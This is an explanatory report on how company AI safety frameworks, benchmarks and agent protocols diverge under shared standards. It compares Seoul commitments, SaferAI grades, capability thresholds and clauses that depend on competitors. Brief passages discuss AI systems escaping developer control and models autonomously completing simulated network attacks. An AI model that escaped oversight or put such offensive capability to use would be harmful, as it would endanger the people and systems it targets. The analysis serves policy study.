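# How shared AI safety standards diverge when companies implement them

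## What a shared standard promises and how implementations come to differ

A shared standard is a commitment, test or protocol that several organisations say they follow under one name. AI companies have signed the same safety commitments, publish scores on the same tests, and connect their products to other software through the same protocols. But each company has to turn the shared text into a policy, a piece of code or a test run, and the results can differ widely under the same name.

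Standards exist partly so that products and procedures can work together, which *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* says they must do as an industrial society grows more complex. Standards also save people work: if two companies test their models in the same way, a buyer can use the scores to choose between them and a regulator can use the scores to decide which model needs a closer look, without either having to rerun the tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for people who test AI systems, names policymakers, regulators and individual consumers among those who use test reports to compare systems. All of them depend on comparability, which lets them take two results from the same standard to mean the same thing.

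AI has three main kinds of shared standard. The one closest to public policy concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks from their models. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to apply stronger protections. Sixteen organisations promised to publish one when they agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The shared standard here is the commitment, and each framework is one company's implementation of it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the longest-standing frameworks with international standards for risk management. The frameworks increasingly had the same high-level structure, but they differed in terms, processes and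 how companies carried them out, and they often didn't explain why a threshold was set where it was. By July 2026 the frameworks were fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. To produce a score, testers also need an evaluation harness, the software that gives the tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. If the model works as an agent, taking actions through tools over many steps, they also need a scaffold, the software that lets it act, including its prompts, tools and limits. When a correct answer can take many forms, another language model, called a judge model, often grades the answers. Testers also differ in elicitation, the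 effort they put into getting a model's best performance. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's measurement institute, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Agent protocols are rules for the messages that pass between an AI application and outside tools such as a calendar or a code repository. Anthropic introduced one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that without a common protocol, each application needed a custom connection to every tool it used, so ten applications and ten tools could require a hundred connections. With a common protocol, each of the twenty programs implements the rules once. The promise to a buyer is that "supports MCP" means the same thing on two different products.

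### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Engineers who write internet standards use a few capitalised words to mark which parts of a text bind everyone. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually cited as RFC 2119, defines these words. (RFCs are the numbered documents that contain the internet's technical standards.) MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an item as truly optional, so one vendor can include it because a particular market requires it, and another can leave it out.

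Under Bradner's definition, anyone who sets aside a SHOULD must weigh the matter carefully but need not tell anyone. A product that leaves out an option marked MAY must still work with a product that includes it, though perhaps with fewer functions. *Interoperability Guidelines*, Durand's guide to writing technical standards, lists overlooking this requirement among ten common mistakes. If a sender MAY include a feature in a message, every receiver MUST be able to process it, and developers who treat the feature as optional for receivers too build receivers that fail.

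Policy commitments can leave their terms undefined. The Seoul signatories agreed to take several steps "as appropriate", but the commitments do not define when a step is appropriate.

### Six ways to differ under one name

Computing standards had this problem before AI standards did. *Difficulties implementing standards* (Egyedi and Dahanayake, 2003) traces incompatible implementations of some computing standards to errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies and parallel options in the texts, and to deviations by the implementers. *Variability in Specifications* (Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal, 2005), written for the consortium that sets web standards, catalogues the ways a text can let products vary and still conform. Six routes to divergence matter most for AI standards.

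An optional clause is a part of a standard that implementers may leave out while still claiming to follow the standard. One example is the line "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" in the official specification, Model Context Protocol (2025). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers (40.55%) required no credentials.

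A standard can also require each company to set a number or level without specifying what it should be. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company chooses its own.

Interpretations differ where the text of a standard covers a point but not precisely enough. Braun's *The S in interoperability* gives an example from JSON, a common format for exchanging data. A file contains two entries with the same name, the first with the value 0 and the second with the value 1. One program overwrites the first value and ends up with 1, while another silently rejects the duplicate and keeps 0.

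Implementations also differ because of vendor extensions, features that one company or project adds to a shared standard and that others need not support. Programmers at GNU, a free-software project, built many into their compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), and some were later added to the standard. A program that relies on extensions that were not added may not compile with other compilers.

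Two organisations may also follow different versions of a standard. METR's *Published company policies*, an index from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework in February 2026, versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, version 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 since then. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of MCP as the protocol's biggest update since launch, with changes to how the two sides communicate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol, the same release gave vendor extensions a more formal status. Additional capabilities can now be provided through optional extensions with their own version numbers.

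Finally, implementations can differ because of exceptions that a company may invoke. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a new edition of the company's safety framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that this edition let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. Under such a clause, one company's obligations depend partly on what a rival does. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

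These routes combine, and Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal warn that their effects multiply. A standard with ten independent yes-or-no options permits 1,024 (2¹⁰) different conforming products.

A company can take any of the six and still claim in good faith to follow the standard. Breaking a rule that plainly binds everyone is a separate problem. *MCPGuard* (2026) uses the term "conformance gap" for the rules an implementation fails to enforce, and reports such gaps in official software kits for MCP.

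### An invented example: one model, 46% and 57%

Suppose two fictional companies, Alder and Birch, each promise extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a certain 1,000-question test. Both test the same model and get the same answers from it. Birch's harness marks 570 of the answers right, a score of 57%.

Alder's harness has a tighter limit on answer length, so it cuts off 80 of those 570 answers before the model reaches its conclusion and scores them as wrong. In another 30, the model gives the right choice in a full sentence, but Alder's scoring script marks them wrong because it looks for a single letter. Alder therefore counts 460 right answers, or 46%. Birch adds the safeguards and Alder does not, yet both have kept their promise.

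A longer test would not help. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so Alder's range runs from 43% to 49% and Birch's from 54% to 60%. Each company can be statistically confident about which side of the line the model falls on, yet the two companies reach opposite conclusions. The margin accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for what the software does with the answers.

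*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators, separates the scoring of answers from the conditions in which the model produces them. Scoring should always match, so Alder's 30 rejected answers are a plain defect. The right conditions depend on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what a model is capable of has to run it in conditions that suit it. A threshold for dangerous ability is presumably meant to catch what a model can do at its best, which would make 57% the better score to use.

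Fixing every setting in the test works in the invented case because both companies have the same model. With two different models, one mandatory prompt might suit the first and hamper the second, and the scores would then be misleading even though the procedures were identical. The Canadian guide adds that overly rigid methods risk encouraging companies to game them. One option is a common minimum that binds every organisation but lets each be stricter. Alder and Birch could agree on the shortest answer limit that either may use, and each could still set a longer one.

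### Divergence that a reader can correct for

Some departures from a standard do little harm because everybody can see them. POSIX, a family of standards for operating systems, requires two common programs to report disk space in units of 512 bytes. GNU's versions use units of 1k because its programmers believe users want them, so they show a figure half as large for the same disk. GNU documents this departure, so anyone comparing the two figures can double GNU's, and it provides a setting that restores the official behaviour.

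Alder could make its own score just as harmless by publishing the length limit and the fact that 80 answers had hit it. A reader could then work out that the true score might be as high as 54%, and that the model might therefore have crossed the 50% line. Nobody outside the company could work that out from the 46% alone.

Most public AI results are reported without all the settings an outsider would need to run the test again. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one necessary setting, and 95.6% lacked the limit on answer length, which was the main cause of the problem at Alder. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had published results. The outside testers'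 entries contained on average 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in technical reports that were not part of the collection, but that helps little if readers have to search for them.

It is harder to establish how far the scores themselves disagree, because for 98.2% of pairings only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores diverged by more than 5%. That cut-off ignores chance variation, however, and in a broader count of every pairing with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% exceeded it.

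Disclosure has limits. The Canadian guide advises testers to withhold questions about weapons, methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. The Seoul signatories may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. In these cases, the public must rely on checks by someone with access to the withheld information.

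Conformance means doing what a standard requires and proving it with a check that others can repeat. For software, the check is often a conformance suite, a fixed set of tests that an implementation must pass. Durand warns that where nobody can test a requirement, conformance depends on how each implementer reads the words, and discrepancies appear only once systems are in use. For example, a tester cannot run a test for a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. For any shared standard, whether it covers AI models, web browsers or banks, we can therefore ask what it specified, what it left open, who checked conformance, and how this affected comparability.

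## Twelve company safety frameworks written to one commitment

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024, consist of eight numbered paragraphs. Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its most capable models, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It also had to explain how it chose those thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it would do if a model exceeded a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories had until the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, to publish all this in a safety framework.

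Companies had to fill in most of the content themselves. The commitments concern "severe risks" but do not list any. A threshold could depend on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or any other relevant factor. The text specifies no test, testing interval or inspector. Companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and explain why.

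Four more companies signed later, for a total of twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the ratings organisation SaferAI, names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics signed in 2024 but appear on neither list.

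### Shared headings, different contents

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve contain safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a trained model. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and the timing or frequency of testing each appear in nine. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven address elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, so the other five companies could skip that work and still follow their own frameworks.

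Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds in METR's count, but this does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which let signatories define thresholds in other ways. The promise to stop is harder to avoid because it covers both development and deployment. By METR's lists, only six frameworks contain conditions for halting both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's contains conditions for neither.

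A framework may cover a topic in almost no detail. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because it states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and does not describe them.

Companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework on severe risks. G42, Google DeepMind and Cohere can all say they have published one. G42's covers biological threats and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out the risk of AI systems copying themselves or acting on their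 own because Cohere considers research into that risk methodologically immature.

### SaferAI's grades

In the March 2026 version of the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues graded the content of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with security measures and safeguards, for example) and governance. They gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A framework got 0% if it did not mention the matter and 50% if it dealt with it reasonably well but left important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The study's appendix gives a reason for every score.

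Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Together with METR's count, the grades show that frameworks can share a heading and still vary widely.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, according to METR | Grades from Stelling and colleagues |
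|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Eight companies at 10% or below for numerical thresholds |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | From 0% (xAI and Naver) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 of 12 | From 10% to 40% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | No company above 50% |
| Timing of tests | 9 of 12 | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Governance scores from 7% to 49%; seven companies at 0% for internal audit |

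The low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore added a more lenient benchmark, a hypothetical framework that combines the best score any company earned on each criterion. It would score 51%, almost triple the median, using only commitments that AI companies had already made.

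The true figure is probably higher than 51%. In the group for analysing and evaluating risks, the study gives the imaginary framework 28%, the same score OpenAI got alone. But OpenAI did not score highest on every criterion in that group. It got 10% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, while G42 got 90%. Using G42's score there would raise the group's score, unless that criterion carries no weight. The four groups count equally, so every four points missing from this group lower the overall figure by one point.

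The correction would support the main finding, that companies could improve a lot by borrowing from each other, but weaken Stelling and colleagues' secondary suggestion that good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. In this group, the imaginary framework beats the median company by only 11 points, and an arithmetical slip may partly explain why the gap is so narrow.

The weights are also open to question. SaferAI's researchers set them according to their own view of what matters, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of the study's six authors co-wrote. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. To test the weights, one can leave out governance and average the other three groups. OpenAI then leads with about 33%, Anthropic falls to 29%, and G42 drops to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The median falls only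 slightly, from 18% to about 16%. SaferAI's choices therefore affect the order near the top, but the scores remain low, at least under this change.

It is harder to tell whether a low score reflects weak practice or thin documentation, because Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not research papers or the reports that companies publish with new models. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing promise, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described having people attack its models without a fixed list of harms to look for. If the company still does this but leaves it out of its framework, the practice doesn't count toward its grade.

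Grades can also make a company look better than it is. xAI earned 75% for its promises to disclose risks to the public, yet it had released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model, despite an earlier promise to share test results. A company also gets credit for committing to a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have good ideas that the leaders could copy, or they may find it easy to make promises that will never be tested because their models are less capable.

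Other graders measure different things and rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%.

So the SaferAI scores are best read as grades for companies' public promises. A low grade still matters, because the Seoul signatories promised to be open, within limits, about how they carry out their commitments. Outsiders can't compare a company's safeguards if they are undocumented, even if they are excellent. Checking whether companies do what they have written down is a matter for auditors and for the laws that now require some developers to publish a framework.

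### Frameworks that change

METR and SaferAI both examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the framework with the highest grade. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so neither assessed the version now in force.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The policy made no general exception for what other developers did, although Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards in one situation, discussed below.

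Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with two lists. For each capability threshold, the policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic uses the industry list as a goal for its planning and lobbying, but no longer promises to meet it on its own.

Anthropic's plans for itself match its industry-wide recommendations more closely for some risks than for others. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, it recommends protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of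 the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise governments on detecting them. It could carry out that plan in full and still fall well short of the recommendation.

Anthropic added some duties at the same time. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, as well as a roadmap of safety goals, and publicly grade its progress on those goals. An outside reviewer must assess any risk report that covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information an independent researcher would need to judge it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports and roadmaps but pointed out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

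Four more versions followed in four and a half months. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.1 as a clarification. Readers had asked whether the threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI referred to progress in the models or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic meant the models. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest, changed the AI research threshold again. It also required that at least 200 employees receive an unredacted risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

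These later edits are modest, but if Anthropic had reported in both March and August that a model was below the AI research threshold, it would have been using a different definition each time. Readers need the framework's version number to compare even one company's results over time.

Anthropic had adjusted the policy to fit its practice before. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in version 1.0. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and therefore weaker tests. That may well be right, but an outsider who sees only the new deadline cannot tell whether the change improved the rule or just made it easier to meet.

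The Seoul signatories promised to give reasons for changing their safety frameworks. Anthropic published long explanations of version 3.0 of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025. xAI's February draft committed the company to having outsiders attack its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment, along with numerical thresholds from the draft, after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, but the next version of its framework referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The companies may have changed nothing in practice, but where they gave no reasons, they seem to have broken one of the few rules in the commitments that left them little discretion.

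*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite came after OpenAI's Astra model neared the highest threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed that threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company was therefore applying its old framework to its most dangerous model yet while writing a new one. Later that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it now wants before large training runs.

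Anthropic's rewrite drew the most criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in advance to such complaints. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be true, because a company can reserve a right in the text and still leave people with the impression that it will never use it.

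The new policy may also conflict with the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and the text has no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could argue that companies may consider any relevant risk factor when setting thresholds, including rivals' models. The commitments do not designate anyone to decide between these readings.

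### Duties that depend on competitors

Several frameworks make a company's obligations depend on what other companies do. The table lists the main clauses. The entry for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based on The Decoder's account, and the entries for Google DeepMind's framework and the older version of Anthropic's are based on Stelling and colleagues.

| Framework | Situation | What the company may or must do |
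|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival develops dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, but must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It must delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
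| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All rivals with highly capable models have strong safety measures | It must match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections | It may adjust its requirements if overall risk does not increase |
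| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Its model adds little risk compared with competitors' models | It may use this to justify deployment |

OpenAI may relax its requirements when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's current version starts with more modest plans and tightens them when rivals are careful or far behind. The difference may be small in practice, because one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. If three competitors had excellent safeguards for their most capable models and a fourth had none, Anthropic would have no duty to delay under any of the three clauses unless it was clearly in the lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

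Anthropic defends this approach as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also fall behind the frontier and lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Stelling and colleagues report a related point from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

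The objection to such clauses is that they help bring about what they guard against. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves. A second company can then cite the first, and a third can cite both. The first company need not have a framework or have made the shared promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when the study appeared, but weak safeguards at either could give companies that had signed a reason to loosen their own. GovAI also worried that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it still preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises that the company would not keep.

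The strength of the collective-action argument depends partly on the risk. Suppose five companies sell models that could help someone build a weapon. A person whom one company turns away can go to another, so strict safeguards at four of them may achieve little if the fifth has none. The argument is much weaker when the risk is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, because rivals' carelessness doesn't reduce the risk from a company's own system. If each of five companies' systems had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9%, and it would fall to 3.9% if one company stopped. Anthropic could still argue that by stopping it would lose the chance to make the other systems safer, though that benefit is much harder to estimate.

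Version 3.4 makes the excuse harder to use. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to push for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

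All these clauses also require a company to judge how well its rivals protect their models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies. The published frameworks are of limited use because the median one scores 18% and some companies do not describe their security at all. A company trying to match its rivals may therefore not know what measures to adopt, and one that wants to relax its rules can easily treat a rival's lack of disclosure as a sign of weak security.

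Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers do not drift towards the most lenient ones. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among leading developers, combined with government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for doing so.

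## Dangerous-capability thresholds: three companies' wording and two models in April 2026

Two companies with different capability thresholds can have different obligations for equally dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for three dangerous capabilities: helping people carry out cyberattacks, helping people make biological weapons, and speeding up AI research.

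Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out in April. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and the company was still using them in September 2026 while it rewrote its framework. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development.

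| Area | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
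| Known biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | High: gives novices meaningful help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale; a lower level covers significant but not severe harm |
| New biological weapons | Can replace the scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without people | No separate threshold |
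| AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI progress accelerates "substantially", or a model can automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers |

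### Cyberattacks: abilities and consequences

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do. A model is High if testers find that it can automate an attack on a reasonably hardened target, even if no one is likely to use it that way. Google's threshold is based on the resulting harm, so someone has to estimate how much more harm attackers would do with the model than in a world without generative AI, which is the baseline Google specifies.

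Under OpenAI's wording, a new model that can break into a typical company's network unaided is High. But if defenders first use the same model to close most of the gaps in their security, the added harm may be small and the model may stay below Google's threshold. A different model might be unable to attack anything by itself but write such convincing fraudulent emails that a million more people lose $10,000 each. It would add $10 billion of harm without doing either of the things OpenAI gives as examples of a High model.

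Google puts no number on "severe scale", so it is unclear whether $10 billion would cross its threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it uses that definition to decide which dangers to track, and testers don't have to show that a particular model would cause that much harm.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the three companies' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) and proposed common minimums. They think OpenAI's High level and Google's threshold describe roughly the same danger, so a shared threshold is feasible there. They found no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

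A company can test in a laboratory whether a model has reached a threshold based on ability, but the ability may turn out to do little harm. A threshold based on added harm is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure that harm before release, and estimates depend on guesses about criminals and defenders. Google partly addresses this problem with "alert thresholds", earlier warning points that draw on test results and expert judgement. Its framework does not give the scores that would trigger an alert.

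OpenAI's approach also depends on judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it was Critical. The threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be, so another company could have seen the same results and waited to classify the model as Critical.

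Anthropic has had no cyber threshold in 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards for later. As Anterola and colleagues point out, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't require it to act on any of the results.

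### Biological weapons: similar wording, separate tests

All three companies have similarly worded thresholds for help with known biological weapons, but Anthropic and OpenAI classify people by their training, while Google classifies them by their resources. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with basic relevant training. A trained specialist with no money would therefore fall outside OpenAI's High threshold but inside Google's.

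The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no baseline for known weapons. Help that a chatbot could already provide in 2023 would count towards Google's threshold but not towards Anthropic's for new weapons.

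A company's wording may not predict its decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met this description if it was read literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. An outsider relying on the published text would have concluded the opposite. In May, Anthropic replaced the wording with the current version, which is about substituting for scarce experts.

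OpenAI and Anthropic share some tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But only Anthropic runs trials that measure how much a model helps experts with a task, and outsiders cannot repeat those trials. OpenAI has a laboratory troubleshooting test that other companies have not adopted. It also tests AI agents with biology software, but has not published the methods for those tests.

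This makes the companies' verdicts hard to interpret. As a precaution, Anthropic has treated Claude Opus 4 and several later models as past its threshold for known weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold. Gemini may have been less capable, or Google may have demanded stronger evidence, and we cannot determine which from the published wording.

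### AI research: replacing people or speeding up progress

For automated AI research, each company has one threshold for AI that can do researchers' work and another for faster progress. For the first, Anthropic requires AI that can replace its entire research staff at up to about five times the cost. OpenAI requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent" and doesn't mention cost. Google requires AI that can, at comparable cost, automate the work of "any team" improving its models. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might be able to do one team's work long before it can do every team's.

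OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, Anthropic's threshold requires the pace to double, and Google's requires a "substantial" acceleration. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, so faster progress that came only from buying more computers would not count.

In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI research tools would not cross the threshold if they only made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, even if the overall pace would be far slower without them. Its reason was that the existing trend might continue. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a process in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

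### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model with strong hacking abilities, and their frameworks led to different results. Anterola and colleagues compare the two models using a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 sequential steps to complete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had used this test for some time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten runs.

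GPT-5.5, from 23 April, finished in two of ten runs. OpenAI classified it as High, introduced safeguards for its release, started a programme giving trusted users wider access, and published the test results. Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April, finished in six of ten runs. Without human direction, it also found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. In Anterola and colleagues' view, it too met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

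The gap between two and six may exaggerate the difference between the models. In April, the institute first reported that Mythos Preview finished in three of ten runs, and the six came from a later evaluation. With only ten runs each, two models with the same chance of success would still produce results at least this far apart about one time in six. The scores are good evidence that both models could finish the attack, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at it.

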